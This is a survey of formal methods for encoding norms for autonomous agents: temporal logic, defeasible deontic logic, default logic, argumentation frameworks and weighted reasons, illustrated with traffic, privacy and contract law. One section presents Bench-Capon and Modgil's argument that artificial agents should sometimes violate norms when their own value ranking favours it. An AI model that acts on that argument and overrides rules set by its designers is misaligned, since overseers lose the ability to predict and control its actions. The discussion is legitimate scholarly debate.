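The formulas that Neufeld and colleagues compile belong to linear temporal logic. They describe the paths on which nobody breaks a rule, and none of them states that anything is obligatory. If "always p" were read as "p is obligatory", "eventually p" would have to mean "p is permitted", because p is eventually true exactly when not-p is not always true, and p is permitted exactly when not-p is not obligatory.

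Governatori tests this reading on an invented Privacy Act. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but destroying the information before looking at it is a defense. The act also forbids collecting medical information, except by those with permission to collect personal information. Suppose a company collects both kinds without a court order, then destroys the personal information unread. It has a defense for collecting the personal information, but the defense doesn't give it permission to do so. The company therefore broke the law by collecting the medical information.

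This company satisfies every formula in the temporal translation of the act. The translation turns the rule that a court order permits collecting personal information into a prediction that whoever has a court order will eventually collect it. Governatori concludes that temporal logic might be unsuitable for real norms. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation instead. They write three temporal formulas that classify every possible course of events as fully compliant, weakly compliant (personal information is collected unlawfully but always destroyed afterwards) or violating. These formulas correctly classify the company as violating.

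Neufeld and colleagues show that each side has a point. Temporal formulas can pick out the compliant paths, but no temporal operator, however cleverly defined, can stand for "obligatory". The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose some formula means "crossing is forbidden" and is true of exactly the paths that comply with that norm. The same must hold for its negation, "crossing is not forbidden".
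2. A car that never crosses complies with the ban, so the formula is true of its path.
3. The negation is a permission, and nobody can violate a permission. Every path therefore complies with it, including this car's, so the negation is true of the path as well.
4. The formula and its negation are now both true of one path, which is impossible.

The same behavior can comply with both a prohibition and the permission that contradicts it, whereas a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A program that is meant to reason about obligations, and not only to avoid bad paths, therefore needs more than temporal operators. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses a separate operator for obligation and includes an algorithm to check whether an agent with a given policy has the right obligations.

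### Better and worse violations

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published the gentle murder puzzle, in which you ought not to kill, but if you do, you ought to kill gently. The second duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the duty to return at once after crossing the line unlawfully. A formula for such a pair requires a definition of obeying it, and Neufeld and colleagues consider two. A path is fully compliant if it violates no obligation. It is weakly compliant if, for every obligation it violates, it fulfills a contrary-to-duty obligation that the violation triggers.

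They prove that each definition makes one of the two duties redundant, assuming that no other norm depends on or conflicts with these duties and that there is no third duty for people who kill brutally.

Under full compliance, the duty to kill gently does no work:

1. A path that fully complies with both duties contains no killing, so it also complies with "do not kill" alone.
2. A path that complies with "do not kill" contains no killing either. The duty to kill gently never comes into force, so the path cannot violate it.
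3. The same paths therefore comply with or without the second duty.

Under weak compliance, the duty not to kill does no work:

1. Take a path that weakly complies with both duties. It cannot contain a brutal killing, because there is no third duty to make up for one. It therefore complies with "if you kill, kill gently" alone.
2. Now take a path that complies with "if you kill, kill gently". If it contains no killing, it violates nothing. If it contains killings, all of them are gentle, so each violation of the first duty comes with fulfillment of the second.
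3. The same paths therefore comply with or without the ban on killing.

| Conduct | Full compliance | Weak compliance | What the two duties imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No killing | Yes | Yes | Best |
| Gentle killing | No | Yes | Worse |
| Brutal killing | No | No | Worst |

Neither yes/no column matches the last column. Weak compliance suits the Privacy Act, where destroying the information makes up for collecting it. For murder it is absurd, since it would permit any number of killings as long as each was done gently. On the road, it would let a driver cross the line repeatedly as long as the car always went straight back.

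The Merchant game shows what an agent does under each definition. In some parts of the forest, bandits attack the merchant, who can fight, hand over the goods or try to escape. Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant two "pacifist" norms: stay out of dangerous areas, and negotiate if you are in one. Handing over the goods counts as negotiating. The map has two dangerous areas, and the merchant has to enter at least one to reach the market.

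Under full compliance, the formula reduced to "never be in danger", and the merchant could not leave home. Under weak compliance, it required only that the merchant give up its goods when in danger, and the best path led through both dangerous areas. A supervisor program that applied the norms at each step, and chose a lesser evil when no action complied, produced the behavior Neufeld and colleagues wanted. Both failures follow from the formulas, not from poor training. The researchers had no working tool to enforce the formulas during learning, so they picked the best permitted paths by hand.

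They suggest combining the definitions in future work, so that an agent aims for full compliance where it can and falls back on weak compliance elsewhere. This would order all three rows of the table correctly, and the merchant would leave the house. But if the agent judged only whole paths, it would still have no reason to prefer entering one dangerous area to entering two. A merchant who enters one and negotiates is weakly compliant, and so is a merchant who enters both and negotiates twice. To prefer the first, the agent has to count violations or weigh them. As Neufeld notes, a formula that is either true or false of a path cannot express how much the path violates the rules.

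A function that assigns costs of 0, 1 and 10 to the three rows ranks them correctly, and *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) suggests graded penalties for such cases. The limit therefore applies to functions that store only "allowed" and "forbidden". A flat cost function can still rank violations if someone supplies suitable numbers and the state includes enough of the past to show which duties are in force. Temporal-logic methods meet the second requirement by tracking the relevant events with a simple machine called an automaton and adding its current state to the state of the world.

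### When lawmakers repeal a permission

Leave oncoming traffic aside for a moment and compare two regulations:

- **A:** No crossing the line, but an obstacle in the lane permits it.
- **B:** No crossing the line when there is no obstacle in the lane.

A and B both forbid crossing on a clear lane and allow it behind a van, so they compile into the same constraint function. Suppose the authorities decide that drivers should wait behind obstacles too. Under A, they can repeal the permission, and the general ban then covers drivers behind a van. Under B, they would have to enact a new prohibition, because drivers could cross behind a van only in the absence of a rule against it, and there is no permission to repeal.

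So no program can reliably update the function from the function alone. Suppose a program receives the function and the instruction "repeal the permission to pass obstacles". If the function came from A, the correct result is a ban on all crossing. If it came from B, there is no such permission to repeal, and the function should stay the same. The program receives the same input in both cases, so it produces the same output, which must be wrong in at least one of them. Watching more drivers would not help, because law-abiding drivers cross in the same situations under A and B.

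The program can add a rule that outranks all the others by overwriting the old verdicts wherever the new rule applies. A rule that ranks in the middle is harder to add. Suppose lawmakers permit drivers to cross in order to pass a slow cyclist, and rank this permission above Rule 1 but below Rule 3, which they now apply to every crossing into oncoming traffic. Crossing to pass a cyclist becomes lawful on an empty road and remains unlawful when a bus is coming. The old function has the same entry, "forbidden", for both situations. To change one and keep the other, the program needs information about which rules support each entry.

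Lawyers face a version of this problem. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force, and Article 42 lets the Security Council authorize military action. Hage, Waltermann and Arosemena (2020), in *Exceptions in International Law*, observe that one can merge the two into a single rule that prohibits force unless the Security Council authorizes it. This rule has no exceptions. In theory, one could convert an entire legal system into rules that match cases to consequences, and judges could apply them by simple deduction, though Hage and colleagues do not think anyone could complete the set in practice. They also point out that a merged rule cannot be traced directly to an official source. If states amended Article 42, somebody would have to find out which merged rules depended on it.

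Programmers handle the same difficulty by keeping the source code, which they edit and recompile when they want to change a program. Similarly, an engineer who keeps the original norms can delete the permission in A and rerun the procedure of Neufeld and colleagues on all the label combinations. The information lost in the flat function then matters little, because the function can be regenerated from the norms. An agent that has learned only the function from demonstrations cannot do this, because it doesn't have the norms.

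## Defeasible deontic logic and rules that can be overridden

An engineer who wants to keep the original norms needs a notation that separates rules, exceptions and priorities, such as defeasible deontic logic. The theorem prover that Neufeld and colleagues use is built on this logic. Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and others have developed the logic since the 2000s, mainly to represent law and to check whether businesses comply with it. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses the logic to encode laws for robots.

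### Facts, rules and priorities

A theory in this logic is a set of norms together with a description of the situation. It can have five parts:

- Facts describe the situation, for example that an obstacle blocks the lane.
- Strict rules, written A → B, have no exceptions. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, "turning right counts as proceeding" is such a rule, and it brings right turns under a ban on proceeding at a red light.
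- Defeasible rules, written A ⇒ B, hold unless something defeats them.
- Defeaters, written A ⇝ B, can block the conclusion not-B but cannot establish B. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, gives the example of a heavy animal. Its weight is a reason to doubt that it flies, but not enough to conclude that it doesn't.
- The superiority relation is the theory's priority relation, and it matters only between rules with opposite conclusions. The entry r > s means that r prevails over s.

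Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, leave out strict rules for simplicity and add a letter to the arrow, ⇒O for obligations and ⇒P for permissions. With ¬ for "not", the first three rules about the solid line become:

r1: ⇒O ¬cross
r2: obstacle ⇒P cross
r3: obstacle, oncoming ⇒O ¬cross
r2 > r1 and r3 > r2

Rule r1 has no conditions to the left of its arrow, so it applies everywhere. The logic distinguishes what is obligatory from what is true, so a theory can contain both the fact that the car is crossing and the obligation not to cross without contradicting itself. The combination is a violation.

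### When an obligation holds

Governatori and colleagues define exactly when a conclusion q is obligatory. Apart from obligations that are themselves given as facts, the core of the condition is:

+∂O q  if  ∃r ∈ RO[q]: r applies,  and  ∀s ∈ R[~q]: s does not apply, or ∃t ∈ R[q]: t applies and t > s

Here +∂O q means that q is provably obligatory, RO[q] is the set of obligation rules with conclusion q, R[q] is the set of all rules with conclusion q, and ~q is the opposite of q. For q to be provably obligatory, some obligation rule for q must apply, and every applicable rule for ~q must be defeated by a stronger applicable rule for q. If the opposing rule is a permission or a defeater, only an obligation rule can defeat it.

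To find out whether the driver must stay put, take q to be ¬cross:

| Obstacle? | Oncoming? | Rules that apply | Opposition to ¬cross | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | r1 | None | Crossing forbidden |
| No | Yes | r1 | None | Crossing forbidden |
| Yes | No | r1, r2 | r2, which no applicable rule beats | Crossing permitted |
| Yes | Yes | r1, r2, r3 | r2, which loses to r3 | Crossing forbidden |

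In the third row, the logic also proves the permission, because r2 applies and overrides r1, the only applicable rule against it. The verdicts match those of the compiled function, but each one has a proof that shows which rules produced it. The function alone could not accommodate the permission to pass a slow cyclist. The logic can do so by adding one rule, placing it in the ranking, and making the change to r3 that the lawmakers wanted anyway.

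The logic treats a condition as unmet unless it is among the facts, so the wording of an exception matters. Suppose a car with a dirty camera detects the van but not the bus. Then r3 does not apply, and the logic permits crossing. If r2 instead required a clear road, as the Highway Code's proviso does ("obstacle, clear road ⇒P cross"), the car would need positive evidence that the road was clear, and a dirty camera would keep it in its lane.

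Several rules can also together support a conclusion that none of them could support alone. In Maher's example, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which are two reasons to classify it as a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which are two reasons not to. Suppose the monotreme rule overrides the egg rule, and the fur rule overrides the bill rule. Neither rule for "mammal" overrides both opposing rules, but each opposing rule is overridden by one of them, so the platypus is a mammal. If a single rule had to override all the opposing ones, the platypus would remain unclassified.

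### Conflicts without a priority

Governatori and colleagues give a version of the park rule in which vehicles must stay out and emergency vehicles must enter, with neither rule taking priority. Both rules apply to an ambulance, so they block each other and the logic proves neither obligation. Entering and staying out are both weakly permitted, because neither can be proved forbidden. The same happens when a police officer waves the driver across the line while a bus is coming.

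Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, defend this result for legal reasoning. They reject forbidding both options, since real legal systems have principles for resolving conflicts. They also reject leaving the question open, because other rules may depend on whether an act is permitted and a judge has to decide the case. The result is reasonable for a court, which can look for a further principle, but it is poor guidance for a car because it permits both waiting and pulling out in front of the bus.

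### Permission as an exception

Not every exception can be written as an opposing obligation. Governatori and colleagues show this with a ban on U-turns at traffic lights that has an exception where there is a "U-turn permitted" sign. If the sign created an obligation that outranked the ban, every driver who saw it would have to turn around.

They therefore represent a strong permission either as a defeater, which only blocks a prohibition, or as a permissive rule, written with the arrow ⇒P. The two representations work almost identically. A permissive rule can block a prohibition even if neither is ranked above the other, but the act is then only weakly permitted. A strong permission can be proved only if rules favoring the permission defeat every applicable prohibition.

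The difference affects what people have to do next. Governatori and Mullins imagine a tax law under which long-term residents of Italy owe tax there on their worldwide income. Section 2 exempts citizens of countries with a tax treaty who keep their fiscal residence at home. Section 3 applies to people who are exempt for any other reason. If they choose not to pay in Italy, they must declare where they do pay. Two people may therefore both lawfully pay nothing in Italy, but only the one without a Section 2 exemption has to file the declaration. A function that marked both as "allowed" would not contain enough information to apply Section 3.

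### What a violator owes

The symbol ⊗ expresses what is owed after a violation. The rule x ⇒O a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory when x holds, and that b becomes obligatory if a was obligatory and the facts do not show that anyone fulfilled it. Governatori and colleagues call this a reparation chain. Rule 4 can join Rule 1 in such a chain:

r1: ⇒O ¬cross ⊗ return

A driver who crosses in front of a bus has violated an obligation, so the duty to return comes into force. If a driver crosses around a van on a clear road, r2 has removed the obligation, so the chain never reaches "return". Moving back after passing the van requires a separate rule.

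However, the facts have no dates. Once the van is behind the lawful driver, "obstacle" is no longer a fact and r2 stops applying. The logic then correctly requires the driver to return, but wrongly records a violation. To avoid this, the engineer has to add a fact such as "crossed lawfully" and write rules that use it.

Chains also help rank violations. Suppose a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else pay 10%. A customer who misses the first two deadlines and pays with 10% interest has complied with the chain, though less well than one who paid on time. If the same terms were written as three separate rules, the customer would have violated two of them. Governatori and colleagues consider the chain the better description of the contract.

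Separate rules are better for the gentle murderer example, because killing gently should not count as any kind of compliance. The logic can express both readings, but someone has to decide which one fits a given norm.

### Why the proofs are fast

Maher proved that a computer can find all the conclusions of a theory in time proportional to its size, provided the rules contain no variables. Governatori and colleagues extended the result to obligations, permissions and chains. They measure size as the number of rules plus the number of times a basic statement or its negation occurs in the theory. The method simplifies the theory step by step:

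1. When a statement is proved, delete it from the conditions of every rule that contains it.
2. When a statement turns out to be unprovable, delete every rule that has it as a condition.
3. When a rule has no conditions left, it applies. Compare it with the rules for the opposite conclusion.
4. When no rules for a statement are left, mark the statement as unprovable.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

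When a van and a bus are on the road, the program deletes "obstacle" from r2 and r3 and "oncoming" from r3, then compares three rules that now have no conditions. It deletes each occurrence of a statement at most once. Because it uses linked lists to find the next occurrence directly, each deletion takes a short, fixed time, and the total time grows linearly with the size of the theory.

A car that runs the prover while driving needs a proof only for its current situation, so it doesn't have to compile every combination of labels.

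Rules with variables take more computation. A rule about any two vehicles has to be written out once for each ordered pair, so 20 vehicles require 380 copies. For a related logic, *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) reports linear time for theories without variables but exponential time for arbitrary theories.

### Horty's defaults and the legal maxims

The philosopher John Horty builds on default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. A default is a rule that a reasoner may apply as long as nothing known rules it out. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), Horty adds priorities and asks which sets of defaults a reasoner could accept. Roughly, an acceptable set contains exactly the defaults that pass three tests:

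- The default's condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the set.
- The set does not imply the opposite of the default's conclusion.
- No stronger default whose condition is met supports the opposite.

If "emergency vehicles enter" outranks "vehicles stay out", the only acceptable set for the ambulance requires the driver to enter. Without a ranking there are two acceptable sets, one for entering and one for staying out. Horty considers two ways to read this. Either the driver faces a real dilemma and ought to do both, or the driver ought to do only what the sets agree on, which is to enter or stay out. Defeasible logic proves neither obligation, because each rule blocks the other. For the driver facing both a police officer and a bus, the dilemma reading has the advantage of showing that either choice breaches a duty. Maher notes that finding what all acceptable sets agree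 on is co-NP-hard even for simple default theories without priorities, so a fast general method is unlikely.

In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, Dennis and Perea del Olmo use Prolog to implement Horty's idea that a plain "ought" holds only by default. In one example, everyone ought to get vaccinated against Covid-19 and wear a mask, and unvaccinated people ought to stay away from work and the pub. There are exemptions for medical reasons and for key workers. For an unvaccinated key worker who cannot have the vaccine, the program lists only wearing a mask and staying away from the pub. For another unvaccinated person, it also lists getting vaccinated and staying away from work. Dennis and Perea del Olmo value being able to add an exemption without editing the general rule.

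Neither approach determines which rule should be stronger. Lawyers traditionally use three maxims to decide this: the more specific rule prevails (*lex specialis*), the later rule prevails (*lex posterior*), and the rule from the higher authority prevails (*lex superior*). Specificity alone is enough to rank the solid-line rules, since r2 covers only some of the situations under r1, and r3 only some of those under r2. But the maxims can conflict, for instance when an old, narrow permission applies to the same case as a new, broad ban.

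### Is specificity a red herring?

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, argue that one of these maxims is unnecessary. Their argument relies on deontic inheritance, a principle about how norms spread between general and specific acts. An obligation spreads from a specific act to a more general one, so if you must wear a helmet, you must wear something on your head. It does not spread the other way, because a duty to cook is not a duty to cook vegetables. A prohibition spreads from a general act to more specific ones, so if you must not cook, you must not cook vegetables.

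They then prove 12 theorems about pairs of norms that seem to conflict. Four typical results, in their own kitchen setting, are:

| Stated earlier | Stated later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You must help cook | You must not help cook | Helping is forbidden |
| You must not cook | Helping cook is optional | Helping is allowed, other cooking is not |
| Helping cook is optional | You must not cook | Helping is forbidden too |
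| You must cook | You must not cook vegetables | Cook something else |

The first three pairs conflict, and in each the later statement prevails. The norms in the last pair don't conflict, since you can obey both by cooking something else, though the specific norm seems to prevail and would do so in either order. Olson and colleagues find that whenever the specific norm prevails regardless of order, inheritance already gives that result without a conflict. They therefore call *lex specialis* a red herring.

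The argument works for its intended setting, in which one person keeps changing their mind about what others should do. If your sister says you may help and later says that nobody is to cook, she probably means you too. But if lawmakers permit drivers to pass a parked van and years later restate the general ban on crossing, the third row of the table implies that the permission is gone, whereas lawyers usually presume that a later general law leaves an earlier special one in place. The theorems about real conflicts also assume that one norm came later, so they do not settle a conflict between two sections of the same act.

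The inheritance principle is open to dispute. Governatori and Mullins discuss a law that bans camping at any time and a norm that permits it on Tuesdays. If the ban strictly implied a ban on Tuesday camping, the two norms would contradict each other. They prefer to treat the step from "never" to "not on Tuesday" as a defeasible rule, which the permission defeats because it is more specific, regardless of which norm came first.

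### Cancelled duties and outweighed duties

A person who does not do what a rule requires may have a secondary duty, depending on whether the rule was overridden or violated. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a rule against having a fence around your house. Dog owners must have a fence, so the prohibition is overridden for them and they have done nothing wrong. Anyone else who puts up a fence violates the prohibition and has a secondary duty to make it white. Someone who sees only that a house has a fence cannot tell which case applies.

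In other cases a person has a good reason for breaking an obligation, or even no choice, and still owes something. Governatori and Mullins take their example from an English case, J. Lauritzen v Wijsmuller (1990). A company planned to use two ships, Super Servant 1 and Super Servant 2, to carry out two contracts. After Super Servant 2 sank, the company could perform only one of the contracts. The court held that it had breached the other and ordered it to pay damages.

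Governatori and Mullins represent this with two chains, and leave both duties in force:

⇒O contract 1 ⊗ damages 1
⇒O contract 2 ⊗ damages 2

The company owes damages on whichever contract it does not perform. The logic allows this because two rules conflict only when one conclusion is the negation of the other, and "perform contract 2" is not the negation of "perform contract 1". By contrast, an exception to the second contract would cancel both the duty to perform it and the damages for not performing it.

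Someone trying to infer norms from behavior may learn little from a person's choice itself. The evidence is whether the person later pays compensation, apologizes or does neither.

### Queensland's overtaking rules

Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues tested the logic on real traffic law in "Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle" (in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, eds., *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, 2023). They encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, by hand. They first picked out the basic statements, then identified what each provision obliges, forbids or permits, put each provision in if-then form and wrote the result in defeasible deontic logic.

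Rule 141, for example, forbids overtaking a vehicle on its left, with exceptions for cyclists, stationary vehicles, vehicles turning right and several other cases. The encoding has 13 basic statements, one prohibition and seven permissions. The program has nearly the same structure as the text of the law, so a lawyer could check them side by side.

To evaluate the encoding, Bhuiyan and colleagues built a program that judges overtaking maneuvers and asked ordinary drivers and experts whether they agreed with its judgments. They used eight traffic scenarios, each with five maneuvers: one clearly legal, one clearly illegal and three borderline.

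| Maneuvers | Agreement on whether it was legal | Agreement on the reason |
|---|---|---|
| 16 clear | 84% | 86% |
| 24 borderline | 59% | 59% |

Bhuiyan and colleagues call the results promising and take the low agreement on borderline maneuvers as a sign that these really were borderline. If so, low agreement on them could hardly count against the encoding. The clear maneuvers are a better test, and on those about one in six of the participants' judgments differed from the program's. We can't tell from the experiment whether the encoding, the scenarios or the participants' knowledge of the law caused these differences, and the paper doesn't report how many people took part. Agreement with drivers also doesn't establish legal correctness, which, as Bhuiyan and colleagues point out, only Australian courts can settle.

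The borderline cases come from vague terms, not from exceptions. Rule 140 allows overtaking if the driver "can safely overtake the vehicle", and the encoding turns this condition into a single true-or-false statement. The logic can represent how that statement affects the permission, but something outside the logic has to calculate whether it is true, using a threshold that somebody chose for what counts as safe.

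### Who writes the rules?

All this depends on people writing the rules and priorities by hand, which is slow and produces varying results. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a study of copyright law by Witt and colleagues, in which different coders wrote very different versions of the same provisions. Agreement improved greatly once the coders shared naming conventions and a method.

A plausible rule can also have bad consequences. In a medical example by Dennis and Perea del Olmo, an 88-year-old woman with anemia refuses further treatment. One of their rules presumes that people with anemia are not in their right mind, so the program disregards her refusal unless she has put it in a living will. Without one, it recommends that the doctor obtain consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin, but it doesn't specify that consent comes before the examination. Dennis and Perea del Olmo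 list time and sequence among the weaknesses of their system. A critic can at least find the anemia rule and change it, which would be much harder if it were encoded in a table of numerical penalties.

In *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic* (2026), Casini, Meyer and colleagues calculate a ranking from the norms themselves. Their method finds norms that apply only in situations the more general norms treat as exceptional, moves them up a level, and repeats. In the standard illustration, birds fly, penguins don't, and a penguin with a jetpack does, which makes three levels. In the solid line example, the method puts Rule 1 on the lowest level and Rules 2 and 3 on the next, and it gets all four verdicts right without handwritten priorities. However, it can rank norms only by how exceptional their situations are, so it cannot determine whether a police signal outranks the rule about oncoming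 traffic, because neither is a special case of the other. It also treats a permission as the mere absence of a prohibition, so it would lose the distinction the Italian tax example depends on.

Language models can help draft the rules. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee et al., 2026) uses them to translate institutional policies into formal rules, including notes on which rule overrides which, and leaves reasoning with those notes to a later program. Such a system reduces the work of encoding rules, but somebody with authority still has to approve the result, as with any statement of the law.

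The objection is strongest for norms that have no text to translate. No statute specifies when a driver should let someone out of a side street, or what excuses a driver who doesn't.

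## Argumentation frameworks and the weighing of reasons

A driver who doesn't let someone out of a side street can usually give a reason, such as an ambulance close behind. The other driver may reply that the ambulance had already turned onto another road. Argumentation researchers model such exchanges by treating reasons as arguments that attack one another and calculating which ones to accept. Their methods also work for written rules, and some recent programs use decided cases to estimate how strong the arguments are.

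### Attack and defense

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced argumentation to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The content of the arguments plays no further role. Suppose a van blocks the lane and a bus is coming. Three arguments then bear on whether the driver may cross the solid line:

- A: The line is solid, so crossing is forbidden.
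- B: A van blocks the lane, so crossing is permitted.
- C: A bus is coming, so the permission does not apply.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. The grounded extension is the set of arguments that a cautious reasoner accepts, and a program can build it up in steps:

1. Accept every argument that has no attacker. Here that is only C.
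2. Add every argument that the accepted ones defend. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker, so A comes in.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. No accepted argument attacks C, so B stays out and the result is {A, C}.

If F(S) is the set of arguments that a set S defends, the steps are F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C} and F({A, C}) = {A, C}. The exception to the exception reinstates the original ban. Once the bus has passed, C no longer applies, so nothing attacks B and crossing is permitted.

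C is weaker than rule r3 in the previous section, which imposed its own prohibition. Both keep the driver in lane while the bus approaches, but if lawmakers repealed Rule 1, r3's prohibition would still apply, while C would have no ban to reinstate. The Highway Code's proviso about a clear road is closer to C, because it limits a permission and forbids nothing by itself.

Now suppose a police officer waves the driver across. This adds argument D, that crossing is obligatory. A and D attack each other, so the grounded extension shrinks to {C}, which doesn't settle whether the driver should cross or wait. Dung also defines preferred extensions, the largest sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. There are two here, {A, C} for waiting and {C, D} for crossing, much like the two acceptable sets in Horty's account.

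### Where the attacks come from

Dung's framework takes the attacks as given. ASPIC+, which Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, revise and extend, derives them from rules and premises. An opponent can attack an argument in three places:

- Undermining targets a premise. A second camera might show that there is no van.
- Rebutting targets the conclusion of a defeasible rule, as when B concludes that crossing is permitted and A that it is forbidden.
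- Undercutting targets the step from premises to conclusion, as C does to B.

The philosopher John Pollock's standard example of an undercutter is a red light. An object's looking red is usually a good reason to think it is red, but not when a red light is shining on it. The light isn't evidence that the object is some other color. Similarly, a dirty camera undercuts the step from "the camera shows no bus" to "the road is clear", though it gives no reason to think there is a bus.

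Priorities determine which attacks succeed. A rebuttal normally succeeds unless the attacking argument is weaker than its target. A and B rebut each other, but Rule 2 outranks Rule 1, so only B's attack succeeds. The officer's signal and the ban are not ranked against each other, so both attacks succeed. Attacks on ordinary premises work the same way, but undercuts succeed regardless of priorities. Modgil and Prakken reason that an undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the conclusion, and a priority in the other direction would contradict it. An opponent can still attack the undercutter itself, for example by pointing out that the bus is parked.

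Undercutters resemble the defeaters of defeasible logic, but an undercutter disables a single rule, while a defeater opposes every rule for a conclusion and can be overridden by a stronger rule.

### Default logic and defeasible logic as argumentation

Dung proved that Reiter's default logic, which Horty builds on, is a form of argumentation. A default theory's extensions correspond to stable extensions. A stable extension is a set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together attack every argument outside the set. Some theories have no such set. Dung's example contains the fact q and a default that concludes p on the assumption that p is false. This self-defeating default leaves the theory without an extension, so a reasoner cannot conclude even q. Preferred extensions always exist and still support q, which is an advantage when a long rulebook contains a faulty clause.

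Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning corresponds to the grounded extension, provided each argument has only finitely many attackers. The defeasible logic of the previous section is similarly cautious about unresolved conflicts, but it can reach a different result with the same rules and priorities. In Maher's platypus example, the monotreme rule beats the egg rule and the fur rule beats the bill rule. The monotreme and bill rules are not ranked against each other, nor are the fur and egg rules, so in ASPIC+ the arguments in each of these pairs successfully attack each other. The grounded extension is empty because all four arguments have attackers, whereas defeasible logic classifies the platypus as a mammal.

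### When an agent should break a rule

In value-based argumentation, each argument promotes a value, such as safety. An audience is an ordering of these values, and an attack fails if that ordering places the target's value above the attacker's.

Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, use this method to argue that artificial agents must sometimes be able to violate norms. Designers usually either remove forbidden actions or give the agent rules to follow. Bollards, for example, remove the option of driving into a park. But if someone has a heart attack in the park, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, so a norm meant to protect park users endangers one of them. Lawmakers can write an exception for ambulances, but not for every emergency. An agent in an unforeseen situation therefore needs to know what the norm is for and how important that purpose is.

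Bench-Capon and Modgil apply this to a driver behind a stationary obstacle. Their law is that drivers keep to their own side. They deliberately leave out its exceptions, so any move into the other lane counts as a violation. Another car is approaching, and both drivers can still stop. Each can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 combinations. If the first driver continues or slows down, the car hits the obstacle, which harms both safety and progress. Stopping sacrifices only progress. Changing lane works if the other driver stops, but causes a head-on collision if that driver continues or slows down. Mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians.

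A driver who ranks safety above progress therefore stops. If nobody is approaching, changing lanes endangers no one, so the same ranking favors crossing. The ranking gives the same results as Rules 2 and 3 for a blocked lane, although nobody has written either rule.

An agent that violates a norm for a good reason may still face a penalty, unlike a driver who uses a legal exception. In *Rules are Made to be Broken*, Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that the agent might reasonably consider the violation worth the penalty.

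### Who ranks the values?

Somebody still has to choose the ordering, and Bench-Capon and Modgil's main illustration shows how hard this can be. In Aesop's fable, an ant works all summer while a grasshopper sings, and in winter the ant refuses to share its food. In the parable of the Prodigal Son, a father in much the same position shares his. One could describe the ant as choosing between its own pleasure and the grasshopper's life, or between justice and compassion. But if the singing entertained the ant, the food would be payment for a service, and justice would favor sharing it. Somebody therefore has to decide which values an action promotes before a ranking of values is useful.

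Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that several orderings may be morally acceptable. They propose deriving orderings from court decisions and from stories that recommend a particular choice, but note that more than one may fit the same decisions. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, leaves the priorities to the designer, within limits based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. For example, putting your own self-fulfillment before someone else's need for food is selfish. Under these limits, a driver who risks a pedestrian's life to save a minute acts wrongly, but the limits don't determine whether a driver should obey the police officer or wait for the bus.

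A plain ordering of values also doesn't show how much an action promotes each value. If safety always outranked progress, nobody should drive at all, because every trip carries some risk. *Rules are Made to be Broken* leaves for future work how to learn value orderings and how to account for the extent to which actions promote values.

The objection is right that the problem of choice remains, but it is smaller because a few ranked values are easier to write down than every exception. Those values also give the ambulance driver an answer that no list contained. Rules still have advantages where designers can foresee the situations. Bench-Capon considers rule-following adequate for small, well-defined systems, and points out that norms make other people's behavior predictable, such as which side of the road they drive on.

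### Reasons with weights

*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) formalizes a common view in moral philosophy, that what we ought to do depends on the balance of reasons for and against an action. Each reason has a default weight, which other facts can change. An amplifier increases the weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter cancels it.

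In their example, your mother has made you promise to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is watching you.

| Fact | Effect | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | Reason for eating it | 2 |
| You would enjoy it | Reason for eating it | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | Reason for giving it to her | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | Reason for giving it to her | 2 |
| She stole a toy today | Reason against giving it to her | 3 |
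| She regrets the theft | Attenuates the reason from the theft | 2 |
| Your mother releases you from the promise | Undercuts the reason from the promise | 3 |

Without the last two facts, eating the cake scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2. Your niece's regret reduces the weight of the theft to 1, and your mother's release reduces the weight of the promise to 0. Eating the cake then scores 2 and giving it away scores 4. An option is permissible if no other option scores higher, and it is required if it is the only permissible one. Giving your niece the cake is therefore required.

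This calculation adds and subtracts the modifiers. Alcaraz and colleagues test four formulas for the final weight of a reason. In these, w is its default weight, S⁺ is the total weight of its amplifiers and S⁻ that of its attenuators:

- Additive: w + S⁺ − S⁻, but never less than 0.
- Multiplicative: w times (1 + a) for each amplifier of weight a, divided by (1 + a) for each attenuator of weight a.
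- Mixed 1: w × (1 + S⁺) / (1 + S⁻).
- Mixed 2: w × (1 + S⁺ − S⁻) if S⁺ is at least as large as S⁻, and otherwise w / (1 + S⁻ − S⁺).

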